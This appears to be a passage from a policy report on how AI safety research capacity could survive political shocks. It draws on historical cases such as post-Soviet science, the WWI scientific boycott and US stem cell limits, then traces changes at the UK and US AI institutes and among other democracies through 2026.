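When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, the state withdrew nearly all its funding for science, and some researchers' salaries fell to $7 a month. By 1993, industry and higher education had about a third fewer researchers than in 1991. Many leading scientists took posts abroad, and Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that thousands of others left science altogether.

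In December 1992, the financier George Soros announced $100 million in support over two years. The first programme gave $500, about a year's salary, to every applicant who had at least three recent publications in approved journals and met a few simple conditions. The programme went from announcement to payment in only four months.

Such a crude rule is useful to researchers because a scientist with three publications is probably much like one with two. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compares scientists on either side of the cutoff and finds that the grant more than doubled publications for those near it. The grant also kept scientists in the profession, and its effects were long-lasting. The individual grants went to over 28,000 scientists and cost about $14 million in total, or roughly $30 million in today's money, less than half of UK AISI's annual budget.

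In a 2011 draft, Ganguli finds that the individual grants reduced emigration only from Moscow. An additional $1,000 for the research teams of top scientists seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept the team leaders productive enough to find a job abroad later. Emergency money can therefore keep scientists available for either a recovery at home or a move abroad.

Supporting AI safety researchers this way would cost far more. Soviet scientists had few other sources of income, so $500 helped them a lot, while a safety researcher who loses a government job can usually get a much better-paid one at an AI company. A donor would have to replace a Western salary, and even that might not be enough.

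The Soviet case also shows what can happen when a host country has no room for newcomers. More than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by NBER, the American economic research organisation. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, rely on the fact that the two countries had specialised in different fields during decades of isolation. Soviet authors published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Any effect of the newcomers should therefore be strongest among Americans who worked in the Soviet specialities.

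Those Americans became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a major paper. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran find no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased total output. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same institutions, but this gain was smaller than the losses among students of Americans in competing fields.

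One likely reason chemistry grew when mathematics did not is that chemical companies could hire more inventors, while the number of university posts and journal pages in mathematics was more or less fixed. A country that wants to take in displaced safety researchers should therefore create new posts for them. If it only lets them compete for existing posts, it will preserve their knowledge but may push out some of its own researchers.

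### Cut off from the frontier, 1914–1926

The best historical parallel to a gatekeeping shock is the First World War, when scientists kept their jobs but lost access to the other side's results. Germany and its allies formed one camp, and Britain, France and later the United States formed the other. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses date stamps in Harvard's library to measure how World War I delayed the arrival of scientific journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it was still around 100. The share of citations that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to older enemy research did not fall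 disproportionately. This suggests that scientists had not seen the newer work, since scientists punishing their enemies would have stopped citing the older papers too.

The study measures the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and comparing fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. Work from the enemy camp had made up 32% of American biochemists' references to top research, but only 6% of American biologists'. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists.

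War disrupts science in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues check several alternative explanations. The result holds when they exclude chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allow for separate yearly changes in each field within each camp. Scientists who had relied on foreign research were also no more likely to die than others. However, the estimate shows only how much worse the dependent fields did than the others, so it cannot isolate the damage that the split did to science as a whole.

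Losing the very best research did most of the harm. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%. More productive scientists also lost far more output than less productive ones. If AI models work like papers in this respect, an open-weight model some months behind the frontier would be a poor substitute for an American frontier model, and the strongest institutes would suffer most from losing access. But the comparison is limited, because someone developing a method for monitoring AI systems can often start with an older model.

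Alliances and neutrality gave some protection. Scientists who had relied on research from allied countries suffered no statistically significant fall in publications. Paper titles from the two camps became less similar and did not regain their prewar similarity until 1930, but titles from neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden did not drift away from foreign work in this way. The productivity estimates cover only the two camps, so they don't show whether neutral scientists also kept up their output. An alliance would also help little if the country that produces the frontier models withheld them from everyone else, as in the worked example.

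### The American limits on stem cell research

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other money. This case is a closer match for a change of policy in one democracy.

*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, used citations to measure the effects. It tracked how much American and foreign scientists built on the key stem cell papers, compared with papers in similar fields. American output was 35 to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign collaborators drove the recovery.

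Private and state funders replaced part of the federal money. In 2004 a Harvard team led by Douglas Melton announced 17 new cell lines, which it had created with private funding and offered to other researchers. That November, California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, although lawsuits held up most of the money until 2007. By then American research had largely rebounded. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

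American researchers could also move abroad. Britain extended its rules in early 2001 to allow stem cell research on embryos, and Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge that year. Singapore recruited foreign scientists for its new biomedical campus. But the pattern of the recovery suggests that collaboration with foreign laboratories mattered more than emigration, because it let Americans keep working in the field without leaving the country.

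This case supports the earlier argument for having several kinds of funder in one country. It also shows that the effects of a withdrawal can be fairly mild when the government takes away only money. Laboratories could ship cell lines to each other, and no company or government controlled a single line that everyone needed. Even so, some American universities had to buy duplicate equipment because researchers could not use federally funded equipment on the new lines.

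### Two institutions that moved

Moving an institution is a different problem from finding jobs for its scientists. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had to leave London because of Brexit. EU governments chose Amsterdam on 20 November 2017, and the agency, with about 900 staff, moved there in March 2019.

In August 2018 the agency said it expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It protected its core work of evaluating medicines and cut back on other activities, such as writing guidelines. It also suspended the routine publication of companies' clinical data and restarted it only in September 2023. The pandemic caused part of that delay, but the agency took just over five years to resume all the work it had cut.

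The European Medicines Agency had 16 months' notice of its destination, and kept its legal mandate and its income from fees. National regulators across Europe did much of the scientific assessment, and they took over responsibility for more than 370 medicines from their British counterparts. A safety institute that a hostile government shuts down would have none of these advantages. The nearest equivalent would be for the Network's members to agree in advance on who takes over which tests.

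The case of Central European University (CEU), which Soros founded in 1991, is closer to a political expulsion. In April 2017 the Hungarian parliament passed a law requiring foreign universities to operate a campus in their home country and to obtain an agreement between the two governments. CEU, which was accredited in New York State, arranged teaching there, but the Hungarian government did not sign the agreement. In December 2018 the university announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna, where the first students started in September 2019.

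CEU took another year to finish moving its teaching. In October 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that the Hungarian law was illegal, too late to prevent the move. CEU had an endowment, and its new city was less than three hours from Budapest by train, so staff could keep their homes or commute. Few safety institutes could move as easily. A government institute could not move as a legal entity, because its mandate belongs to the government that created it. Another country could only hire its staff and copy its methods.

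### What decided the outcome

Displaced scientists did best where employers could already use their skills. American chemistry had companies and university laboratories ready to hire, and the émigrés attracted new researchers. But a government can also create academic jobs quickly. Turkey reorganised Istanbul University in 1933, and it was among the universities that received the most dismissed academics. In AI safety, UK AISI has enough experienced staff to train a sizeable group of newcomers, but a small institute would probably have to grow before it could do the same.

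Borders were only partly open even for famous refugees. Moser and colleagues describe how the United States demanded guarantees from relatives and, once war had begun, large cash deposits, which barely 10% of Jews on the waiting lists could provide. Prejudice kept others out. The chemical company DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Safety researchers today face ordinary work visa rules, which are much less cruel, but getting a visa can still take months. Those who do classified testing may also need a security clearance, which is hard for a foreigner to get.

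AI safety differs from these cases most in the equipment it needs. A mathematician could work almost anywhere, and a chemist could use the host's laboratory. The finding that bombed buildings mattered less than dismissed scientists comes from a time when most research needed little expensive equipment, so it probably doesn't apply to frontier testing, which needs a lot of computing power. Researchers who move can take their expertise, and perhaps their testing software if its owner allows it, but not their computing power or their access to an unreleased model. The host would have to supply the computing power, and each developer, or its government, would have to agree to the access.

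Some AI safety work is therefore much easier to move abroad than the rest. Theory and policy research can move roughly as easily as mathematics did, and research on open-weight models can move to any country with enough chips. Pre-release testing may not be able to move at all. A second centre abroad would protect it only if that centre had its own access to unreleased models before the shock.

Speed mattered in every case, and the simplest help came fastest. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up a council to find posts for dismissed scholars in April 1933, the same month as the law. Soros's programme paid quickly because it counted publications instead of reviewing proposals. AI safety has less time than either, since UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within months. A move as slow as the medicines agency's would leave a testing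 team with outdated knowledge of frontier models. Standing job offers and a reserve fund would help, because a host could use them without waiting for a new budget.

The famous cases may also make relocation look easier than it is. Patents and papers record the people who kept working, and an institution that falls apart has no recovery to study. The census by Becker and colleagues avoids part of this problem by including little-known academics, but its main outcome is whether people emigrated, and some emigrants may never have done research again.

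Few scientists may move abroad even in a disaster. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, finds that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, but only about 5% of the most prolific ones were publishing with a foreign affiliation. That share would probably be higher after a purely political shock, because Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving. For AI safety, the bigger loss may be people who stay in the same city but take jobs building AI products, and counts of researchers who moved abroad would miss them.

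## What changed inside the US and UK institutes

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes, and both institutes still test frontier models. Neither has been through anything like the dismissals of 1933 or the collapse of Soviet science, so it is harder to judge whether they lost safety capacity. The answer differs for their mandates, budgets, staff and published work.

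### The British renaming

On 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, launch cyber-attacks or commit fraud. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

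Leaving out bias narrowed the institute's work, at least on paper. When the institute opened in November 2023, it planned to evaluate how far AI systems could help malicious users, how they affect society (including through biased outputs), how secure they are, and whether people could lose control of them.

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which was not quite right, because it gained a team and stopped covering bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He explained that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He added that the government cannot ignore risks that come "from the models themselves" without a malicious user. Loss of control therefore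 stayed in the mandate, although the press release left it out.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

The British government's ties with the companies it tests have grown. The press release about the new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. In October 2026, HM Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These ties don't seem to have softened UK AISI's published findings so far. In December, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network, although AI companies sometimes welcome proof of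 how capable their models are.

### Growth in London

Estimates of UK AISI's financial lead over the US centre differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts it at almost six to one, not the eight to one that ABC News reports. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI policy.)

Congress gives the US centre up to $10 million a year. This year the centre can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings its total to about $15 million. At UK AISI's current rate of spending, the Treasury's extra £120 million would pay for nearly two more years of work.

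Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. UK AISI also funds researchers elsewhere, including through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control that opened in July 2025 with £15 million.

The institute has gained influence too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Their warning to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, is on the institute's site (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

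Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the directors believe, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems. An institute that worked only on weapons, hacking and crime would have had little reason to write such a letter.

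Burnham responded with four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One calls for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. That could let outside testers see how companies train their models.

The session also suggests that the institute has support from both main parties. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it, and a Labour government renamed it and gave it more money. Burnham, who is also Labour, gave Sunak credit for "a global asset". This makes a sudden reversal in Britain less likely than if only one party supported the institute. However, the advantage of a close relationship with the prime minister is personal, and the next prime minister may want different advisers.

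### The American renaming

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was more combative than Kyle, complaining of "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security" and promising that these would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

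The tasks listed in the same statement differ less from the earlier work. The centre would continue to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security risks. It would also coordinate evaluations with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to have their models tested under President Biden. By May 2026 the centre also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

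Three features of the list were more political:

- The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and search the latter for hidden backdoors and foreign influence.
- It would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

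The institute had a different emphasis under Biden, when its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke in 2024 of reducing the risks of AI models and of watermarks to tell synthetic content from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The 2025 list omits watermarking. Before then, the institute also worked with allied countries on common conditions for companies.

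What counts as a "demonstrable" risk depends on who applies the word. Nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future system will escape human control, so a strict reading would rule out much of what worries safety researchers. Kyle explicitly keeps such risks in scope in his letter. Lutnick doesn't mention them in his statement, although he introduces his examples with "such as", which leaves some room for them.

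The task of resisting foreign regulation matters more for a geographic hedge. Since June 2025, the Network's American member has been officially required to oppose rules enforced by another member, the European Commission. The two can still compare test methods, but European officials have reason to be careful about what else they share.

The budget stayed almost the same after the renaming, since Congress had also provided up to $10 million in 2024. Some staff left, starting with Kelly in February 2025, before the renaming, but the centre kept some of its best-known experts. In July 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, was still its head of AI safety, and Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

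The American centre's published work changed more than its budget. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After the renaming, the centre's public evaluations were mostly of Chinese models. Lutnick presented the first, in September 2025, as a victory for American AI. Three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had trailed four American ones on almost every benchmark, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported. By December 2025, the centre was also scoring how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (CAISI, 2025).

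A political purpose doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and two months later it found that another Chinese model was closer to the frontier. If staff had been told to flatter American companies, they would probably have reported a steadier American lead.

### A centre without a permanent director

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US centre and lost the job four days later. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) describes this dispute as the background to Burns's removal. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's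 hostility to Anthropic.

Few people outside the AI companies have worked on frontier models. If a previous employer's dispute with the White House can disqualify a candidate, the centre has fewer experts to choose from, and those who join can't be sure of keeping their jobs.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in.

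Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, doubts that these departures were routine. In a letter to Lutnick, he cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The official account of Fall's departure may still be true, but it does not explain why the job stayed empty for so long.

ABC News reported that by November the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money, which is plausible because the administration had largely ignored its advice earlier that year.

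The centre also lost a formal protection. On 19 August, the Commerce Department revised the scientific integrity policy for all its agencies, including NIST. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops promises to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and wording on independent review. In another letter, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) objected that the change also removed an explicit ban on political interference. Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither accuses anyone of altering an AI evaluation. But staff who were ordered to alter one would now have less written policy to cite if they refused.

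### The halt in publication

In June 2026, officials told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

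Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But UK AISI routinely publishes how far a model got without publishing the attack itself. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help the whole American research community, and asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

The pause was also incomplete. On 8 July the US centre released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025.

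Two weeks later the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

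The joint test shows that British and American testers could still work together seven weeks after the executive order. The centre was also still free to publish reports on Chinese models, the subject of both its summer reports. Americans could therefore read their government's assessment of Kimi K3, but they had to rely on a British institute for many of the public findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest systems.

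Even the work on Chinese models became narrower. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study censorship in Chinese models and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna's letter cites reports that the latest evaluations no longer covered censorship. The administration thus seems to have dropped a task it had added a year earlier.

### Washington takes more interest

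Federal interest in frontier AI grew in 2026, but most of the new authority went to agencies other than the US institute. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. These agencies also decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

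Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work that the US centre was already doing. The change may have increased the country's overall safety capacity, since the NSA has far more money and cyber expertise than a centre with $10 million. But the new results are secret, which made the change a gatekeeping shock for everyone else.

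On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The first deadlines came in December. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

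The centre's newest name came from an executive order that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This renaming was cosmetic, since the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

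A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director or classifying the results. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into statute and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call. The bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

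### Were the renamings cosmetic?

Supporters of safety work could see the new names as cover for continuing the old work. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the American change as continuing the core mission with bipartisan support. Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School saw the same change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

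The tasks give each side something:

| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Tests of frontier models before release; research on loss of control | Tests of frontier models; voluntary agreements with developers; joint tests with UK AISI |
| Began or grew | Criminal misuse; advice to the prime minister; grants | Comparisons with Chinese models; resistance to foreign regulation; evaluation of AI for federal purchasing |
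| Stopped or shrank | Bias and freedom of speech | Public reports on American models; published censorship results; watermarking as a listed task |

The view that the name change was camouflage is mostly right for Britain. The institute lost one subject but kept its work on loss of control, and its budget and influence grew. The new name may not have caused that growth, because models became far better at hacking during the same period, which would have frightened ministers whatever the institute was called.

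In the US, MacKenzie's view held up well for about ten months, while the centre kept its budget and continued testing. Then Mythos made test results valuable to more powerful people, and the centre, with no statutory basis and a tiny budget, could not defend its role. The 2025 renaming neither caused nor prevented this. Carvao was right about public accountability, but the main losses came from decisions about staff and secrecy a year later.

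Britain adopted the word "security" first and still publishes more, so the word alone probably doesn't explain the secrecy, even if it makes it easier for intelligence agencies to take over. One difference is that UK AISI mainly tests other countries' products. A British report that an American model is dangerous does Britain little harm, whereas the same report from Washington could embarrass a national champion or reveal a weapon. If this difference explains the secrecy, a foreign institute may be a better source of public findings on American models even when American politics is calm.

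The US and UK institutes went in opposite directions on money, leadership and publication after both countries replaced "safety" in their institutes' names within four months of each other. The name changes suggest a high correlation between the two countries' policies, but an estimate based on names alone would understate how much the British institute protected the field in 2026.

It is hard to judge the quality of an institute's tests from its mandate and budget. According to Transformer, OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and a later model, Fable, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. This is only weak evidence that British testers do better work, because companies choose whom to credit and the US centre may report its findings through classified channels.

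Another measure of an institute is whether anyone acts on its results, since even a well-run test adds little protection if nobody uses it. The US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of them, but its evaluation apparently had little effect on that decision. A larger budget or a longer list of tasks would not have given the evaluation more influence.

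### State laws and non-profit evaluators

State laws offer some protection against a change in Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. A president cannot repeal either law, and both apply to the most important companies more directly than any law in Canada or Japan could.

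State laws replace only part of the US centre's work. They yield information from companies, but the centre runs independent tests, and no state has a comparable team of testers. Congress could also override all the state laws at once, a common-cause shock within one country. A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan combined a statute for the centre with limits on many state AI laws, so it would have added one safeguard while weakening another. Most Democrats found the limits too broad, and the draft stalled. By early December, Congress was considering three newer proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place, but none had become law, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

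Non-profit evaluators are closer to a substitute for the centre because they test models and publish results. The June order to stop publishing did not apply to them. But a company can limit what they publish. In the November session with Burnham, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can also limit what a government institute publishes, but the institute has ministers who can complain on its behalf.

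Demand for auditors under the Accord could bring evaluators more money and better access, but it could also make them dependent on the firms that hire them. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required frontier developers to use auditors licensed by the US centre, so a hostile administration could have pressured developers and auditors through one office. Evaluators have no right to see the NSA's classified assessments, and an American non-profit may know as little about them as an institute in London or Tokyo.

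## Whether other democracies shifted at the same time

An AI safety institution in another country protects against a policy reversal in Washington only if that country's government doesn't reverse its policy too. In 2025, many democracies seemed to turn away from AI safety at the same time. By late 2026, most of those governments were again calling for tests of frontier models.

### The retreat of 2025

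Kraus (2025) collected the evidence for a common retreat in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article in the American law and national security publication Lawfare. It begins with the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, whose leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity in June 2025 that never used the word "safety". The statement covered concerns about power grids and who might miss out on the technology, but left out deepfake fraud and AI-enabled biological threats. In 2023 the G7 had asked AI developers, in its code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

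The G7 leaders were still interested in technology in 2025. Digital topics made up 47% of all the commitments in their declarations that year, after growth at every summit since 2009, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

The international AI summits changed in the same way. Safety was the main subject in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments and investors announced more than a hundred billion in AI investment, and US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The American and British governments refused to sign a closing statement on AI ethics.

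Kraus's evidence from defence circles is weaker. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders, AI companies signed a pledge to limit the risks of AI in elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 had a section on misuse. In 2025 the alliance published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some "acquisition and procedural risks" in exchange for speed. Kraus reads this as greater tolerance of risk from AI as well, but the quoted phrase refers to mistakes in buying equipment, which are very different from the dangers that safety institutes study.

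Legislation shifted too. The European Commission withdrew a draft directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act. Britain kept postponing its AI bill. Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, and some commentators considered South Korea's new AI law much friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

Kraus also lists counter-examples but considers them "increasingly the exception". American states were still passing AI laws, and standards bodies were still drafting guidance on testing. The Canadian and British institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding, and several institutes were testing models together. Britain held its first AI dialogue with China. Governments also backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research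 priorities.

The evidence of retreat consists mostly of speeches, joint statements and bills, while much of the work that continued was technical. Kraus makes a good case that political leaders paid less attention to safety in 2025, but a much weaker case that their countries lost the safety capacity a hedge depends on.

### Why governments moved

Kraus gives the Trump administration much of the blame for the retreat, alongside geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. Dates help to separate these causes, because a policy adopted before November 2024 can hardly be a response to Trump's election. The table sorts the main moves by their most likely cause, though several of these judgements are uncertain.

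| Date | Move | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | American leadership under Biden |
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | Domestic politics and competition for investment |
| November 2023 to November 2024 | Governments announce safety institutes and form the Network | Imitation, with British and American leadership |
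| 2024 | NATO plans faster adoption of new technology | Military competition |
| February 2025 | Paris summit concentrates on investment | Competition for investment |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Unclear; perhaps a wish to stay close to Washington |
| First half of 2025 | Commission withdraws the liability directive | Competition for investment, perhaps with American pressure |
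| June 2025 | United States renames its institute | Domestic politics |
| June 2025 | G7 statement leaves out "safety" | American pressure, probably |
| December 2025 | The Network drops "safety" from its name | Imitation of the British and American changes |
| September and November 2026 | Two international calls for testing and oversight | Security incidents that alarmed many governments at once |

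France changed its position on AI regulation about a year before the 2024 US election, so US politics alone cannot explain the shift. In 2022 the French government had proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By June 2023 the new French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, was warning that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Late that year France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead.

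According to Kraus, France was planning the Paris summit and questioning the liability directive, which was later dropped, well before Trump won.

American influence still mattered, and under Biden it had encouraged other countries to focus on AI safety. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the White House, so part of the shared concern about safety in 2023 reflected American policy. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. He had also talked of annexing Canada, which hosted that year's G7 summit. The other G7 leaders therefore had good reasons to avoid an argument about AI safety, whatever their private views.

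Joint statements exaggerate how closely governments agree. All seven G7 members have to accept a statement's text, so a single reluctant government can keep a word out of it. The 2025 statement is good evidence of what Washington would sign but not of what Ottawa or Tokyo wanted, so it should count as one observation rather than seven.

The choice of countries for a hedge depends on which cause was strongest. If American pressure was the main cause, the best partners are countries that Washington can't easily threaten. If governments were mainly competing for investment, any country that hopes for an AI champion of its own may turn against safety rules, even when American politics is calm. France fits the second explanation well. Canada fits it less well, since it is home to the AI company Cohere, yet its prime minister signed both of the 2026 calls.

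### The Network's new name

The proposal to rename the Network was a small test of whether its other members would follow Britain and the United States. Members discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada in mid-2025, after the British and American institutes had changed theirs, but did not approve it because some objected. This account comes from the head of South Korea's institute, in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). Members also agreed to keep cooperating although their national policies were diverging, and Britain was to take over the leadership from the United States after November.

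The objections lasted about five months. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members remained in the network after the change.

The members who objected could delay the change but either couldn't or chose not to prevent it. A new name also made practical sense because two of the best-known members no longer called themselves safety institutes. France's body had never called itself one, and its name refers to evaluation and "sécurité", which covers both safety and security.

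The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A group with "safety" in its title would have been harder to describe that way in Washington. If dropping the word kept American testers in the network, it was a fairly good trade for the other members. But the episode gives little reason to think they would resist giving up something more important, such as access to models.

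### What the members did afterwards

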